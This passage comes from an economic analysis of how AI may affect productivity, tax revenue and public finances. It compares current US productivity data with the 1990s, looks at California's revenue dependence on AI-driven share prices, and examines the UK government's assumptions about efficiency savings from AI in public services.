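Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, takes a middle position. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, which would be about a tenth of the pickup (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He thinks perhaps 10 percent of companies have worked out how to use AI well, while most have barely started and some are less productive because they have hired people to experiment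 with it. He expects productivity to grow about 2.5 percent a year, well below the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

The formula gives a similar figure. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of tasks, firms use it for 10 percent of that work, and the gain on the work where it is used is 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying these together, and then by labour's 60 percent share of income, gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. An effect that small is nearly impossible to find in national data. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that he saw no AI gain in the figures for 2024 and 2025.

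#### Compared with 1996 to 1998

The reading problem in the 1990s was the reverse of today's. Official productivity figures showed no acceleration, while most other evidence suggested one.

| | 1996–98, as seen then | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity growth | About 1 percent a year since 1990, with no pickup | 2.3 percent a year since 2019, up from 1.5 percent |
| Output growth | Much faster than forecast | Little changed from before the pandemic |
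| Hours worked | Growing quickly | Barely growing |
| Inflation | Low and falling | About 3.5 percent |
| Profits | Strong | Strong |

The test that convinced Greenspan in 1996 no longer points to hidden productivity gains. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.2 percent and productivity by 2.4 percent, so labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.8 percent. Profits per unit at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 percent, and workers' share of output fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947. Prices are rising faster than labour costs per unit, so firms' margins can widen without hidden productivity gains.

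Supporters of the J-curve can still object that firms' spending on reorganisation doesn't appear in output, which would make today's TFP figures too low. Syverson found a weak link between industries' AI use and their contribution to the pickup, though chance could explain it. The link more than doubles if he leaves out retail, which sped up with little AI, but he warns against dropping a case because it doesn't fit the pattern.

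A staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) suggests watching whether AI's effects spread beyond investment to jobs and to productivity across the economy. Output may be especially worth watching, because productivity and hours grew quickly together in the 1990s boom and have not yet done so in the current one.

### Past errors applied to today's forecast

CBO expects GDP to grow by about 1.8 percent a year, which implies growth of about 1.5 percent in output per worker. The table shows what GDP growth would be if CBO's forecast of hours were right but its productivity forecast had the same error as each of four past forecasts with large productivity errors. Figures are in percent a year.

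| Forecast of productivity growth | Forecast | Outturn | Error | GDP growth now, with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1974 | 2.4 | 1.4 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| CBO, 1997 | 1.2 | 2.9 | −1.7 | 3.5 |
| Social Security Trustees, 2006 | 1.8 | 1.2 | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| OBR, 2010 | 2.2 | 1.3 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

The band therefore runs from 0.8 to 3.5 percent. In 2036 the economy would be 9 percent smaller than CBO forecasts at the bottom of the band and 18 percent larger at the top. For comparison, CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* estimates that the productivity surge of 1996 to 2003 made the US economy 14 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

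The top of the band is on the high side, because CBO's 1997 error covered only the nonfarm business sector and came partly from statisticians' later decision to count software as investment. Allowing for both lowers the top to around 3 percent. Productivity errors can also partly cancel out in GDP, as they did in the United States after 2001.

Forecasters also tend to predict too little productivity growth during a boom, then too much after it ends. In *Missing productivity*, the newsletter writer seriouslymarvin found this pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and CBO's 1997 forecast and the Trustees' 2006 forecast fit it. If CSIS is right about the cause of the recent pickup, a forecaster who raises the assumption in response could be making the second error.

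The next table compares the AI forecasts with the band. For forecasts of AI's extra growth, the table shows that growth plus 1.7 percent, CBO's forecast without its own AI adjustment.

| AI outcome | GDP growth, percent a year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 1.8 | Inside |
| Aghion and Bunel's estimate | 2.4–2.8, depending on extra investment | Inside |
| White House forecast | 3.0 | Inside, near the top |
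| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 3.2 | Inside, near the top |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 3.4 on average for 2024–30, 5.4 in 2030 | Inside on average, outside by 2030 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 4.5 | Outside |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 6.9 on average for 2024–30, 15.4 in 2030 | Outside |

In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, growth averages only 3.4 percent from 2024 to 2030, similar to another IT boom. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027, so growth could look ordinary and then, within two or three years, move outside the range that past errors suggest.

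A planner can't use this record to estimate how likely 5 percent growth is. None of the four errors involved a technology that does research, so its absence from the table is weak evidence against it. But growth has been fairly steady for two centuries, through both electricity and computers, which is a good reason to want strong evidence before planning on a break from that trend.

Karger and colleagues' survey combines each economist's uncertainty with the disagreement among them, and the middle 80 percent of the resulting forecasts for 2025 to 2029 runs from 0.7 to 4.6 percent a year. The bottom of that range almost matches the bottom of the band from past errors, but the top is about a point higher. This suggests the economists see at least a one in ten chance of growth faster than any past error would imply.

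## How AI-driven growth would reach tax revenue

A budget office could predict AI's effect on productivity exactly and still get tax revenue wrong. Governments tax pay, profits and gains on shares at different rates, so revenue depends on who receives the extra income and in what form. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of British growth but raised its forecast of revenue, partly because it expected workers to receive a larger share of income. AI could do the opposite, raising output while shifting income from workers to company owners.

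### Equal growth, unequal revenue

Suppose AI makes two economies 10 percent larger. Workers still receive 60 percent of national income in economy A, but their share falls to 55 percent in economy B. Both governments collect 40 percent of labour income and 17 percent of profits, which are roughly Britain's effective rates.

| | Before AI | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
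| Labour income | 600 | 660 | 605 |
| Profits | 400 | 440 | 495 |
| Tax on labour income | 240 | 264 | 242 |
| Tax on profits | 68 | 75 | 84 |
| Total revenue | 308 | 339 | 326 |

Economy B gains 18 in revenue and economy A gains 31. A forecaster who predicted B's GDP correctly but assumed a constant labour share would overestimate revenue by about 4 percent. Overestimating growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for ten years would produce the same error. The OBR's much-debated 2025 cut to its productivity growth forecast was smaller, at 0.3 points.

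At these rates, revenue as a share of GDP equals 17 percent plus 0.23 times the labour share. Each percentage point of GDP that moves from pay to profits therefore lowers revenue by 0.23 percent of GDP, or about £8 billion a year in Britain. Including taxes on spending, which the example leaves out, would probably make the loss larger, because people who own a lot of capital tend to save more of their income.

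The gap is harder to see in US tax rates. The top rates are 37 percent on wages and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, and the corporate rate is 21 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). If a company earns $100, pays $21 in corporate tax and distributes the remaining $79 to a shareholder who pays 23.8 percent, the government collects almost $40, slightly more than the income tax on $100 of top-rate wages. But retirement accounts and charitable endowments own many of the shares, and other investors can put off the tax by not selling. If only a quarter of the $79 is taxed a second time, the total drops to about $26.

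John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of Yale University's Budget Lab estimated that federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline if GDP grew rapidly, by 3.3 percent a year, and labour's share of income fell, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). If labour's share stayed at its 2026 level, the gain would be about twice as large. This is plausible, because four years of growth 1.5 points above CBO's forecast would make the economy about 6 percent larger, and 6 percent of the $6.5 trillion of revenue in CBO's baseline is about $390 billion. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the $216 billion gain.

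The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks a collapse of the tax base is highly unlikely (ITIF 2026). It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology, and it built a model to find how far labour's share of income must fall before revenue drops. In the example above, that share would have to fall from 60 to below 48 percent before a 10 percent larger economy produced less tax revenue than before, so ITIF is probably right that growth will still raise revenue. But a budget office needs to know whether revenue will match its forecast, and a 5-point fall in labour's share is enough to cause a large shortfall.

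Growing inequality could raise tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues modelled a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point to annual TFP growth and all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households, with the split between labour and capital unchanged. Those households paid 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. After thirty years, federal debt is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in the baseline, compared with 39 points lower if everyone's income rises proportionally. Forecasters therefore need to predict both how income is distributed among households and how it is split between pay and profits, because higher pay for top earners raises revenue and a shift from pay to profits lowers it.

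### Interest, benefits and lost jobs

Faster growth also changes government spending. Dynan's estimate for evenly shared growth allows for higher interest rates. If rates didn't change, perhaps because foreign investors sent more money to the United States, debt after thirty years would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP.

Health spending may be the most doubtful part of the forecast. When CBO models faster growth, it leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years. But health costs have historically risen faster than GDP, and when insurance became more expensive, the government usually increased its subsidies. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes a model in which higher interest costs and health spending exceed the extra tax revenue. Health spending rises in that model because people with higher incomes want more health care, and because prices rise in a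 sector whose own productivity grows slowly. The article reaches the opposite conclusion from Dynan's, largely because it treats health care differently.

If AI raises profits but not pay, payroll tax revenue is immediately lower than it would be in a boom that also raised wages. Social Security also spends less on benefits, because new retirees' benefits follow wages, but that saving takes decades to build up.

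Job losses reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. Dynan and colleagues consider a case in which AI keeps about 3 million more people out of work at any given time. If each had earned $1,000 a week and nobody else earned that pay instead, the government would lose about $24 billion a year in payroll taxes, before counting income tax. Unemployment insurance typically pays half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, which would cost up to $39 billion for 3 million people. Neither sum is large relative to a deficit of $2.2 trillion, but the cost could be much larger if Congress extended benefits or created new programmes.

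In the Yale group's most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). With major job losses and more government help for displaced workers, the outlook still improves, but by less.

### The Brookings estimate

The working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, July 2026) combines these channels in one model and simulates the federal budget over ten years. Ben Harris and William Overcash work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and Neil Mehrotra works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The model includes the usual effects of higher GDP and interest rates, and adds effects that AI in particular might have on death rates, the number of people working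 and defence spending.

One analysis ran four scenarios: a broad productivity boom like earlier ones, a boom that disrupts the labour market, a boom concentrated in health, and a combination of all three. In the first, a "once-in-a-generation" boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion in 2036, about 5 percent of the GDP CBO projects for that year.

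The three economists then list five effects that could together take back more than half of the gain.

| Effect | Size, as Bove reports it |
|---|---|
| Longer lives mean more Social Security and Medicare recipients | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Income moves from pay to profits, which bear less tax | – |
| Fewer people work, and more claim benefits | About 6 million fewer workers by 2036 |
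| Higher interest rates | About $60 billion more in debt costs by 2036 |
| An AI arms race raises defence spending | More than $350 billion over the decade |

Interest and defence together come to roughly $100 billion in 2036, a small part of the more than $1.1 trillion that the five effects must total to cancel half of the saving. If each additional retiree cost $60,000 a year, longer lives would add another $180 billion. Most of the rest would probably have to come from lost jobs and the shift from pay to profits, so the size of the offset depends mainly on what happens to workers. A loss of six million workers would be similar to the loss during the pandemic, and probably permanent.

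Harris and colleagues found that the GDP growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. By a rough calculation, their best case, a deficit of 2 percent of GDP, would require the economy to be about 24 percent larger in 2036 than CBO expects. This assumes that federal spending matches CBO's projection of about $11.4 trillion for that year and that revenue stays at 17.8 percent of GDP. Real growth would have to be about 4 percent a year for a decade, above the 3.5 percent at the top of the range that past forecasting errors suggest. Lower administrative costs in health programmes, which the paper treats as a possible saving, would reduce the growth required.

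### What a fall in share prices would cost

Higher share prices can raise tax revenue years before AI raises productivity. When investors expect AI to raise profits for decades, they pay more for shares now, and governments collect tax as people sell those shares or receive them as pay. That revenue can also disappear while productivity is growing as forecast, as it did in the United States after 2001.

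In a scenario the OBR modelled in November 2025, a 35 percent fall in share prices worsens Britain's current budget by £16 billion in 2029–30, almost three-quarters of the £22 billion margin that Chancellor Rachel Reeves had just set aside. The loss is about as large as the OBR's estimate of the revenue lost from its productivity downgrade, and about three times the roughly £5 billion that AI's contribution to productivity would raise by the same year.

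The fall also adds £121 billion to public sector net financial liabilities, the measure used for the government's debt target. This measure is debt and other financial liabilities minus financial assets. Extra borrowing explains only part of the increase, since even losing £16 billion a year for four years would add only £64 billion. Much of the rest probably comes from a fall in the value of public sector investments, especially the large shareholdings of local government pension funds.

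### California's AI windfall

California's tax revenue depends more heavily on the stock market than that of either national government. The richest 1 percent of residents pay nearly half of the state's income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). In *The 2026-27 Budget* (November 2025), the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's non-partisan budget adviser, reported that income tax receipts were growing at double-digit rates while the rest of the economy was weak. Payroll employment had not grown all year, sales of taxable goods were flat, and corporate tax receipts were growing more slowly than usual. The office attributed the growth in income tax receipts to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and technology workers' pay.

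The office chose a "middle-ground" revenue forecast, below what recent tax payments implied but tens of billions of dollars above what the state would receive after a crash. It did so because three signs resembled those at earlier market peaks that ended in crashes: the returns investors were likely to earn, their borrowing to buy shares, and the amount of shares that households held. It advised legislators to treat any revenue above the forecast as temporary.

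Suppose a state will collect $240 billion if share prices hold up and $180 billion if they crash, and there is a one in three chance of a crash. A forecast of $220 billion, the average outcome, will be either $20 billion too low or $40 billion too high, but it has no bias. A forecast of $240 billion will be right two times out of three and $60 billion too high the third time, which gives it a smaller mean absolute error but an upward bias of $20 billion. The cautious forecast makes sense if cutting services in a crisis does more harm than leaving some money unspent in a good year.

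In January 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration projected a deficit of about $3 billion, compared with the office's $18 billion. The January edition of *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to the administration leaving out the risk of a stock market crash. Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, told CapRadio (2026) that his own revenue forecast would have been even higher if it had followed the stock market.

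So far the caution has made the office's forecast less accurate. Tax payments in December and January beat even the governor's projections by about $6 billion, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. In November the office forecast revenues and transfers of $223 billion for fiscal 2025–26. By May the administration expected $245 billion, with about $3 billion of the difference coming from larger withdrawals from reserves. In a May edition of *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the office called the administration's new revenue estimates reasonable. Income tax receipts had risen by nearly 50 percent in three years.

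The office bases its warning on what happened after three earlier upgrades to the state's revenue forecast.

| Forecast upgrade | Size of upgrade | Later fall in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | $12 billion (8 percent) | $13 billion (18 percent) in 2001–02 |
| May 2006 | $8 billion (4 percent) | $16 billion (17 percent) in 2008–09 |
| May 2021 | $42 billion (13 percent) | $45 billion (21 percent) in 2022–23 |

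The office used only three cases, which it chose because they occurred during booms in asset prices. They are better evidence of how large the losses can be than of when the next one will come. The fall came two years after the 2006 upgrade, so a legislature that had saved all the extra money from the start would have faced two years of complaints that it was hoarding.

California has saved little of the current windfall. The office's November 2025 forecast added $11.1 billion to expected revenue over three years, but constitutional formulas committed $7.0 billion of it to schools and community colleges and $3.4 billion to reserves and debt payments. The governor's May 2026 plan still relied on about $20 billion from withdrawing reserves and skipping deposits. The office recommended depositing $20 billion instead. It estimated that a repeat of the market fall after 2000 could cause a revenue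 shortfall of $100 billion, compared with $65 billion over two years after the milder fall of 2022.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's latest outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget* (November 2026), calls the boom an apparent speculative bubble. Technology shares in the Nasdaq-100 index have risen by more than 150 percent since late 2022. The office again forecasts revenue below recent trends, and expects a $2 billion deficit at the end of fiscal 2027–28. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that the deficit would then grow to $15 billion a year by 2028–29, or to $35 billion if the market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027. Petek said that closing even the $15 billion gap would mean undoing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or introducing a tax larger than the state's existing surcharge on top earners. Governor-elect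 Xavier Becerra presents his first budget in January.

### How long the AI boom could support receipts

Recent results support the optimists. Cautious forecasts of California's revenue have been too low, and in October 2026 employers withheld 15 percent more income tax from pay than the budget had estimated, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). CBO also underestimated federal revenue in 2025, probably in part because asset values rose. If AI companies become very profitable, their profits and their shareholders' gains could raise receipts for years, even as labour's share of income falls.

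For that to happen, share prices would have to keep rising, not just stay high. Suppose investors own shares worth $200 that cost them $100, and each year they sell a fifth of their holdings and buy new shares with the proceeds. Their taxable gain in the first year is $20. If prices then stay flat, the remaining untaxed gain is $80, down from $100, and the next year's taxable gain is $16. To keep it at $20, prices would have to rise by about 10 percent in the first year. Capital gains tax can therefore fall when share prices level off, even without a crash.

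Companies would also have to report taxable profits. US law lets them deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it, so a company that earns $10 billion and spends it all on new servers may owe no corporate tax that year. To test the tax system, Brookings has published an extreme scenario in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little profit to tax. Investment on today's scale also delays tax, though less severely, and the government collects the revenue later only if the investment pays off.

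Finally, the companies would have to keep the gains. If competition drives down the price of AI services, customers benefit and real GDP rises, but the dollar incomes that governments tax may hardly change, much as low inflation held them down in the late 1990s.

Congress could make the revenue less dependent on these conditions by taxing capital more heavily, and Iselin told Axios that without substantial changes the government will be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". But forecasters can't count on a change in the law. AI shares could also do badly even if the technology succeeds. California's analysts point out that the internet transformed the economy, yet investors in 2000 had still paid far too much for internet shares.

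## Savings that governments expect from AI in public services

Governments also make productivity assumptions about their own services. When a finance ministry sets a department's budget several years ahead, it often assumes that the department will be able to do the same work for less, and lowers the budget to match. The British government did this in its June 2025 Spending Review, and many departments listed AI and other digital tools among the ways they would meet their savings targets.

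Overestimating efficiency savings in public services costs the Treasury more than overestimating output in the wider economy by the same amount. If private companies produce £10 billion less than forecast, the Treasury loses about £4 billion of tax, but if public services miss £10 billion of expected efficiency gains, ministers have to find the whole £10 billion or accept worse services. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) also pointed out in October 2025 that better productivity in public services raises GDP but, at least in the short run, brings in no extra tax.

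### How an efficiency assumption lowers a budget

Suppose a department spends £200 billion a year and demand, pay and prices don't change. The Treasury assumes the department can do the same work for 2 percent less each year, but the department saves only 1 percent a year. The table shows the result in billions of pounds. Figures may not match exactly because of rounding.

| Year | Budget, assuming 2 percent | Cost of the same services, at 1 percent | Shortfall |
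|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196.0 | 198.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 192.1 | 196.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 188.2 | 194.1 | 5.8 |

The shortfall grows every year and adds up to almost £12 billion over three years. It is easy to overlook because budgets usually rise. If demand and pay pushed the department's costs up by 5 percent a year, the Treasury would raise the budget by about 3 percent a year. That would not look like a cut, but the shortfall in the third year would be nearly £7 billion.

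HM Treasury (2025) planned to increase day-to-day spending on the National Health Service (NHS) in England by 3.0 percent a year above inflation, to £226 billion by 2028–29, while expecting the NHS to become 2 percent more productive each year.

A department that misses its efficiency target can overspend, in which case the Treasury covers the difference during the year or adds money to later budgets. The department can also stay within budget by doing less. In 2025–26 the NHS broadly kept to its budget for the first time in over a decade, but Warner's *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?* attributes this partly to slower growth in hospital activity. Staying within budget is therefore weak evidence that a department has become more efficient.

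### What the current plans assume

The 2025 Spending Review required every department to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5 percent by 2028–29. The IFS counted almost £14 billion of planned efficiency gains in service delivery, including £9 billion in the NHS, and another £2 billion of cuts to central administration. These plans leave out schools' core budgets, local councils, the devolved governments and overseas aid, which together make up around two-fifths of day-to-day spending on public services.

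To compare the plans with the past, the IFS used two measures of productivity. Input productivity is the amount of service that departments produce from a given quantity of staff, equipment and supplies. Funding productivity is the amount they produce for each pound, after inflation. The two are related:

funding productivity growth = input productivity growth − growth in the real price of inputs

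The table gives growth in percent a year. The past figures for input productivity come from the ONS. The last row gives the IFS's estimates of what the plans imply. The IFS estimates that funding productivity would rise by 2.3 percent by 2028–29, and the table gives this as an annual rate.

| Period | Input productivity | Funding productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
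| 1997–2019 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Plans to 2028–29 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Between 1997 and 2019, public services became slightly better at using their staff and equipment, yet a given level of service became more expensive. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the cause in the 1960s. A teacher can't teach many more children now than thirty years ago, but a school has to raise pay roughly in line with the rest of the economy or its staff will leave. The cost of a lesson therefore rises even if the school wastes nothing. AI could weaken this effect if it let each teacher, nurse or caseworker do more.

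The NHS has the best chance of meeting its target. ONS figures show healthcare productivity rising by 0.9 percent a year from 1997 to 2019, while social care became less productive. Public service productivity then fell by 14 percent in 2020 and was still below its 2019 level in 2024. NHS England estimates that hospitals' funding productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 2022–23 but is still around 8 percent below its pre-pandemic level. At 2 percent a year, hospitals would be about as productive in 2029 as they were in 2019, so the plan only requires them to return to a level they have already reached. Growth during this recovery is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards, when the NHS would need new sources of growth.

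By October 2026 the IFS was more worried. Harvey-Rich, in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, advised the chancellor to focus on departments' existing plans rather than seek further efficiency savings in the Budget. Snape (2026), in *Public service spending*, noted that growth in departmental spending was slowing while pressures on budgets continued. In November 2025, Chancellor Rachel Reeves had already reduced her spending plans for the later years of the parliament. Civil Service World's *Budget 2025* quotes Nick Ridpath of the IFS warning that governments often fail to deliver the future cuts they promise.

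The IFS estimated in 2025 that the government would need an extra £9 billion in 2028–29 to provide the services it had promised if departments achieved only half of their planned gains, and £18 billion if they achieved none. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the margin against the government's main borrowing rule at £15 billion in 2029–30. If the £18 billion cost continued into that year, it would exceed the margin, and ministers would have to raise taxes or cut other spending to meet the rule.

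### How much depends on AI

Many departments include AI in their plans, usually as part of a wider programme of digital reform, so its share of the £14 billion is hard to isolate. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, expects digital improvements to save £407 million in total between 2025–26 and 2028–29. The tax authority, HMRC, expects to save £549 million through online services and better IT. Both figures include savings from conventional work such as moving forms online.

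The IFS judged that the benefits of AI could be large but were highly uncertain. It cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth across the economy over the next decade. If public services gained as much on top of their long-run growth rate of 0.2 percent, their productivity would grow by 0.45 to 0.8 percent a year, less than the 1.0 percent the plans require. Adding the same gain to the faster growth of 2009 to 2019, an unusually good decade, gives 0.95 to 1.3 percent, which is roughly enough to make the plans plausible.

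Timing also matters, because the plans end in 2028–29 and the gains from AI may build up slowly. The government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* reports that the technology ministry thought the digital and AI savings were achievable overall, provided departments kept investing in digital systems. *10 Year Efficiency Projections* covers a longer period, and some departments' figures in it assume investment in years for which they have no budget yet.

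The government's record on large IT projects is a reason for caution about the savings expected from AI. Of the 22 major projects with an official assessment, only four were rated highly likely to succeed. The National Audit Office (NAO) reported in 2024 that HMRC's earlier digital services had reduced demand for phone calls and letters by less than HMRC expected.

### Where the £45 billion figure comes from

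Ministers have often cited a much larger estimate from the government's January 2025 *State of digital government review*, that full digitisation of public services could produce more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7 percent of public sector spending. That is about three times what departments expect in their plans from all sources by 2028–29.

A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), breaks down the total in billions of pounds a year. The parts add up to 46 rather than the stated total, presumably because of rounding.

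| Source of the benefit | £ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | 36 |
| Moving services online | 4 |
| Reducing fraud through digital checks | 6 |

According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials scaled up the results of an internal study of central government, the NHS and the police to cover the whole public sector. The £36 billion is an estimate of the potential benefit from automation, not a forecast of what departments will achieve by a given date.

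A weakness of this method is that a result from one part of the public sector may not apply to another, because an official who processes applications spends more of the day on work that software could do than a care worker or a soldier does. The minister also said that the savings would require substantial investment, which the government was still estimating, and that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable, meaning that they would reduce spending. She gave no figure for that proportion, although it is the most important one for setting a budget.

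In 2026 the House of Commons science and technology committee called the estimate "minister-led hype", according to WireByte. The committee argued that such optimistic projections could hinder attempts to modernise public services.

### Time saved and money saved

Suppose an official costs £50,000 a year and AI saves 5 percent of their time. A productivity estimate would include a gain of £2,500. The government saves money only if the department employs fewer people or gives the official work it would otherwise have paid somebody else to do. If the official answers more letters or checks more claims, the public may get a better service, but the budget doesn't change.

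Most of the published evidence is about time savings. Research by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that civil servants spend about 30 minutes a day on email and that AI could cut this by over 70 percent, saving about 21 minutes. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to the government, cites this research. The saving is an estimate of what AI could do, not the result of a trial.

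In late 2024, the government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for a three-month trial. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a working day. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the trial did not show that departments spent less. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time its staff saved made them more productive.

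To turn saved time into lower spending, departments would have to cut jobs. The government plans to reduce their administration budgets by 16 percent after inflation by 2029–30, and staff account for 79 percent of those budgets. The IFS calculated that headcount would have to fall by 18 percent if pay rose as the OBR expected. Even if departments could convert all of the reported 26 minutes into fewer posts, they would achieve only about a third of that reduction. The government had set aside £150 million to pay people to leave. The IFS thought this might save £100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the administrative pay bill.

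### What auditors found in earlier programmes

Britain has set efficiency targets before. In 2004 Peter Gershon, a businessman and senior official, reviewed public sector efficiency for the Treasury, and the government adopted a target of £21.5 billion in annual gains by 2007–08. By late 2006 departments had reported gains of £13.3 billion. The National Audit Office examined those claims in 2007 and divided them into three groups.

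| NAO's judgement of the reported gains | £ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly represented efficiencies | 3.5 | 26% |
| Represented efficiencies, but with measurement problems | 6.7 | 51% |
| Did not yet demonstrate efficiencies, or might be substantially wrong | 3.1 | 23% |

The auditors could therefore confirm only about a quarter of the savings. They didn't conclude that the rest was false, but official statistics show little sign of a large improvement. A gain of £21.5 billion would have been about 4 percent of public spending at the time, yet both measures of public service productivity fell on average between 1997 and 2009. Productivity could still have risen in a few of those years, and the statistics miss some improvements in quality.

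The 2021 Spending Review set another target of 5 percent over three years, the same as the current target. In 2024, as that period was ending, productivity across public services was still below its pre-pandemic level.

Departments usually measure a saving against what they would otherwise have spent, which nobody can observe. Suppose a hospital group expects its costs to rise from £100 million to £105 million, but they rise only to £102 million. It can report a saving of £3 million even though it spent more than the year before. If the original forecast was £2 million too high, only £1 million of the saving is real. Managers with a savings target also have a reason to forecast high costs.

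The latest figures use this method. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports savings and efficiencies of £16 billion in that year, or 4.1 percent of the relevant budgets, about twice the 2 percent target. Only £9.2 billion of this came from efficiency, which the Treasury defines as getting the same or more output for less money, or more output for the same money. The other £7.2 billion came from reductions in planned spending, for example because demand fell or ministers dropped a policy. The efficiency part alone was about 2.3 percent of budgets, still above the target. But departments supplied the figures, and the NAO has not audited them. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* urged the chancellor to publish as much detail about where they came from as the previous government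 had.

Technology and digital transformation accounted for £366 million, or 4 percent of the efficiency gains and less than 1 percent of the £45 billion estimate. HMRC saved about £26 million by retiring old systems and cutting software licence and hosting costs, and DWP saved about £24 million because better online services reduced phone calls. The Cabinet Office saved about £42 million by controlling what departments spent on communications and marketing. The Treasury's technology category probably leaves out some gains from AI, because departments could record digital redesign of a service under a different heading, and about a quarter of all efficiencies had no detailed breakdown.
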